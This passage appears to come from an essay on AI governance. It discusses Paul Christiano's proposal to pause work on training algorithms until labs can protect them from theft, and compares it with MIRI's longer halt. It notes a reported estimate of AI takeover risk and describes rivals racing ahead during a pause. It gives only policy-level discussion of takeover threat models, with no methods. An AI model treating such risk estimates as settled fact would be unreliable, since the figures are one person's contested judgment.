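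Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a laboratory later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Yudkowsky's estimate that the leading group would have about a year to itself assumed that nobody stole the code immediately. If Christiano is right, nobody can count on that, and even a long lead may be useless.

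His pause would be much shorter and narrower than MIRI's halt. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve, whereas MIRI expects a halt to last decades. He would stop work on algorithms rather than take control of chips, and the companies could begin without a treaty. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

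If only OpenAI and Anthropic paused, their rivals could carry on. A six-month pause would let a rival three months behind pull ahead, unless it joined in or had depended on the leaders' ideas for much of its progress. Christiano's proposal would at least leave rivals with fewer new ideas to steal. But if they can develop their own ideas, a pause that starts with these two companies will soon need the help of governments, including China's.
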